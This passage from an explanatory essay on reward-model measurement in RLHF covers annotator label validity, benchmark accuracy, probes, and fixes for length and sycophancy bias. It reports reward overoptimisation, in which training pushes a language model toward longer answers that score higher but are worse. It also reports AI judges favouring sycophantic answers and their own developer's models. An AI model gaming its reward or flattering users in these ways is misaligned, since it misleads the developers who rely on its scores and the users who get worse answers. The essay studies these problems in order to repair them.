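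Matching is the weak point because preferences have no correct answers. Testers can match people on a mathematics test by how many questions they answered correctly, but the matching question in the example is itself a preference judgment, which the groups may also read differently. One group might imagine what it would want on the day of losing a job and the other what it would want a week later, and this difference in interpretation would look like a difference in values.

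Researchers who study hate speech have faced the same problem. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) applied the Rasch model to annotators' labels without assuming that any label was correct, so it treated a person's score as a tendency to label comments as hateful, not as an ability. Comparing annotators with similar scores can reveal that a group judges particular comments unusually harshly given how strict it is overall, but it cannot show whether a group that is stricter about everything has different values or a broader definition of hate speech.

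Researchers in that field have run such tests. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) used factor analysis and found that strict invariance failed between older and younger annotators and between annotators with different personalities. A failure at the strict level may mean only that one group's ratings are noisier, so it is weaker evidence that the groups read the same material differently.

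Nobody appears to have published a DIF analysis of the preference labels that train reward models. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend one but did not run it. The analysis needs several questions about each answer, many annotators who judge the same answers, and information about those annotators. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus comes close to providing such data. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), 11,143 people rated its comments on ten items, such as insult, respect and violence, and 70 of the comments have more than 200 ratings each.

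Preference datasets usually lack at least one of these features. Most PRISM participants judged different answers from one another, and PluriHarms covers only harm. *HelpSteer2-Preference* contains separate ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and written reasons for each preference. Researchers could use those reasons to look for different interpretations of "helpful" if enough annotators had judged each answer.

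### What benchmark accuracy measures

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers in which one is labelled as better, and count the model as correct if it scores that answer higher. According to Elle, the best models exceed 95% accuracy on RewardBench. Mire and colleagues explain that some of RewardBench's labels come from people, while others are based on the assumption that a stronger language model's answer is better than a weaker one's. Accuracy on such a test therefore measures agreement with labels similar to those used in training.

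If the test labels share an artifact with the training labels, models that learn the artifact score higher on the benchmark. In the earlier example, the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time. On those pairs, a model that favours length is 60% accurate, compared with 50% for a model that measures only quality.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) show how much simple features can improve agreement with labels. They trained ten language models on preference data from Anthropic, and none reached an AUC of 0.74. Adding the answer's length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal raised the best AUC to 0.84. Refusals and toxicity can be good reasons for a choice, so the improvement isn't necessarily an artifact. But a developer who saw only the higher AUC couldn't tell whether the model had become better at recognising good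 answers or at predicting annotators' habits.

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates that a single score doesn't show why a reward model ranks one answer above another. For a question about mitochondria, a reward model gave 1.23 to a short, correct answer and −0.92 to a long, wrong one. This ranking is right, but the model could have reached it by detecting the error or by scoring shorter answers higher.

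Huo and colleagues test whether a reward model represents each of six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They freeze the reward model and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each quality from the model's internal representation of an answer. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains information about that quality.

The results differed widely by quality. On harmlessness, probes on one reward model built on Llama 3.1 were 90.9% accurate, compared with 80.4% for the language model it came from. Probes on a small reward model built on Gemma were only 54.5% accurate, compared with 68.7% for a Gemma model without preference training. The small reward model still had the higher average across all six qualities, so the averages alone would not have shown that it did worse on harmlessness.

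Some of the high scores may mean little. Probes of five reward models had exactly the same accuracy on complexity, 90.9%, on a test of 1,038 answers. This is unlikely unless the probes made nearly the same predictions, for example by always choosing the most common label. Comparing each probe's accuracy with the share of answers that have the most common label would show whether the probes were doing no better than that.

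Even a sound probe shows only that a model has information about a quality, not that the reward depends on it. Huo and colleagues also measure how close an answer's representation lies to typical examples of each quality, and interpret closeness as a sign that the reward relies on that quality. But a model could represent length accurately and give it no weight. Bharadwaj and colleagues change one feature and observe the score, which gives more direct evidence of what the reward depends on.

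### How training enlarges a small artifact

When developers train a language model to earn high rewards, they usually also penalise it for moving too far from the original model. Christian and colleagues give the ideal result of this training:

new probability of an answer = original probability × e<sup>β × *r*</sup> / *Z*

Here β sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The labels don't determine the constant added to the reward for each prompt, but this constant cancels out.

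If two answers are equally good and the original model would give them equally often, but one is a unit longer, the longer answer gets 0.4 more reward when γ is 0.4. The table shows how often the trained model would give the longer answer.

| β | Share of longer answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

At β = 1, the model gives the longer answer about as often as annotators choose it. At β = 10, it almost always gives the longer answer, although four in ten annotators would choose the shorter one. The preference for length can also outweigh quality. If the longer answer's lower quality reduces its reward by 0.3, its total reward is still 0.1 higher than the shorter answer's, and at β = 5 the model would give the longer answer 62% of the time.

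When the artifact is small, most of the gain from optimising for reward is still a gain in quality. Suppose a developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, and that quality and length vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. If γ, the weight on length, is 0.4, the selected answer will on average be 1.64 standard deviations better than a typical one and only 0.66 standard deviations longer.

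The problem gets worse once a model's answers are about as good as it can make them, because adding length is then the easiest way left to raise the reward. If readers dislike very long answers, the reward will keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation. It can happen even if the reward model was accurate on its original test, because training produces answers unlike any that the annotators compared.

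Developers sometimes average several reward models to make them harder to exploit. Oprea and Bâra conclude from earlier research that such combinations are more robust but still have weaknesses that training can exploit. Averaging also cannot remove a preference for longer responses that all the models learned from the same labels.

### AI judges

Companies increasingly use language models instead of people to label answers. Fatigue doesn't affect a model's judgments, and developers can have it judge the same pair of answers many times at little cost. Whether its labels avoid the problems of human labels depends on how developers check the model.

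Researchers usually check an AI judge against human labels. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that agreement with human labels is good evidence only if those labels are valid. They compared how several research teams had used SummEval, a set of summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original annotators rated five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. The teams gave their AI judges other scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and did not always use the original definition of fluency. Even if the AI and human ratings correlate highly, it is therefore unclear what they both measure. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that AI judges mix up separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

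*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a psychometric model to test whether seven AI judges' measurements stayed stable when the prompt changed and whether they matched human assessments of quality. The stability test can expose a bad judge without human labels, but the comparison with human assessments is affected by any flaws in those assessments.

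AI judges have biases of their own. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 chose answers from models made by OpenAI, its developer, 12 percentage points more often than people did.

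The order of the answers also affects AI labels. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports that AI labels agreed with human ones 63.03% of the time when the answer people preferred came first, and 69.30% when it came second. Developers can reduce this bias by having the AI judge each pair in both orders. That would not remove a preference for flattery, because an answer is equally flattering in either position.

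How often AI judges agree with people depends heavily on the subject. *Automated Concept Discovery* found agreement of about 70% on a mixed collection of preferences but only about 30% on Reddit questions about academic life and the law. In a choice between two answers, 30% is well below chance, so the AI judges and the Reddit users seem to have favored opposite things. The figure does not show whose judgment was better. The Reddit labels also reflect the institution that produced them, since people there react to comments for many reasons besides quality.

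How closely AI judges agree with people also depends on the quality being judged. Contreras compared individual AI and human ratings of 300 pieces of AI writing, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.51 for how guarded the writing was and 0.45 for verbosity, but only 0.16 for boldness and 0.12 for deference. These figures may be somewhat high because Contreras selected the pieces to cover a wide range of scores. A developer might therefore use an AI judge in place of people to measure verbosity, but not deference.

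Combining people and AI may work better than using either alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* relabelled a set of human-verified comparisons in several ways and reported two rates of agreement with the verified labels for each. The rates were 75% and 63% for AI alone, 81% and 76% for people without AI tools, and 93% and 84% for the best combination, in which people guided the AI and gave it relevant examples. However, the comparison favours the combined method if the verified labels came from a similar process.

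### When predicting choices is enough

A developer could reply that none of this matters as long as the reward model predicts what people choose or the finished product improves. Padmakumar and colleagues note that preference judgments are cheap to collect and have been surprisingly effective at making language models friendlier and more helpful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that how much invalid labels harm finished models is an open question.

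The strength of this defence depends on why the annotators' judgments count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: annotators may extend the designers' own judgments, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority over how the system should behave.

If annotators judge on the designers' behalf, predicting their choices accurately is enough only when those choices match what the designers would have decided, which the designers can check by judging a sample themselves. If annotators provide evidence, for instance about whether medical advice is correct, predicting their choices is a poor substitute for checking the advice. If annotators have authority, their choices matter in themselves, and predicting them comes closest to being enough. But this is also the case where it matters most that the annotators represent the right people and had a view at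 all.

The defence is sound for a narrow claim, such as "this model predicts which of two ordinary answers our annotators will pick". The label is then the outcome of interest, as rearrest is for a police force planning its staffing. Calling the same score a measure of human values requires evidence about the people, the question and the artifacts. Even the narrow claim is no longer safe once developers optimise a model against the reward, because that model's answers may differ greatly from those the annotators compared.

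A better product is a good defence if the developer measures the improvement independently, for example by testing whether users solve their problems. The defence is weak if the measurement comes from an AI judge with the same bias toward length or flattery. Huo and colleagues report that their probes helped train a language model that won 5.2 percentage points more comparisons on the AlpacaEval test. An automatic evaluator decides those comparisons, so the gain doesn't show whether people would also prefer the answers.

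### Repairing reward models

One fix is to train the model directly that a feature does not make an answer good. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on the original chosen answers paired with the altered rejected ones. The average gap between how often models and people favoured the features fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the effect varied by feature.

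| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The method made things worse for the two features that the reward models had not already overvalued. The design makes this predictable, because in every new pair the answer with the feature is also the one that annotators had already rejected. Feature and label therefore coincide perfectly, as police photographs do with the label "criminal", and a model can learn from such pairs that lists are bad. Adding the feature to good answers too, and asking people to judge the results, would teach the model how much the feature is worth instead of always counting it as a fault.

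Average RewardBench scores hardly changed after this repair, which is reassuring for developers who fear that removing an artifact will damage a model. But agreement with people changed by several percentage points, and the average scores barely reflected that change.

Another way to correct for length bias is to estimate the effect of length in the Bradley-Terry formula and subtract it from the reward. Dubois and colleagues built a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval for a similar purpose. But longer answers often contain more information. If one extra unit of length brings 0.3 of real quality and 0.1 of bias, and the rest of the model does not capture that quality, the estimated effect will be 0.4. Subtracting all of it removes the bias but also penalises thorough answers. Choosing the right amount to subtract requires pairs that differ in length but not in information. Bharadwaj and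 colleagues' modest gain of 3.4 points suggests that even such pairs do not easily solve the problem.

Neither repair addresses opposite preferences, because the reward is still a single number that doesn't record disagreement. Padmakumar and colleagues tried to make the size of the reward difference reflect how many people would agree. They had a language model judge each training pair ten times and calculated a margin *m*, which is 1 if all ten judgments agree, 0.8 if they split nine to one, and 0 if they split evenly. They then used σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected) − *m*) in training, which pushes the rewards further apart when more of the judgments agree.

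This raised the model's correlation with people's estimates of the split from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several correct answers, but hardly changed the result for prompts with one correct answer. The test had only 106 pairs from prompts with several correct answers, so the improvement could be due to chance. The ten judgments also came from one AI model, and the random variation in its answers may not resemble disagreement among real people.

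A reward model with a margin still cannot distinguish a population of indifferent people from one that is evenly and strongly divided, since both give a reward difference near zero. A distributional reward model could distinguish them by predicting a range of scores, or a separate score for each group. To train one on human judgments, developers would need labels from several annotators for each pair and a record of who gave each label. A DIF analysis would require the same data.

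Developers can also reduce disagreement before collecting labels by stating what annotators should judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* recorded the intended preference for each pair in advance, which improved the AI labels and helped avoid the conflicting pairs from which reward models had learned text format. A detailed specification works well when a company wants annotators to extend its own judgment, but when the aim is to find out what people prefer, it partly determines their answers.
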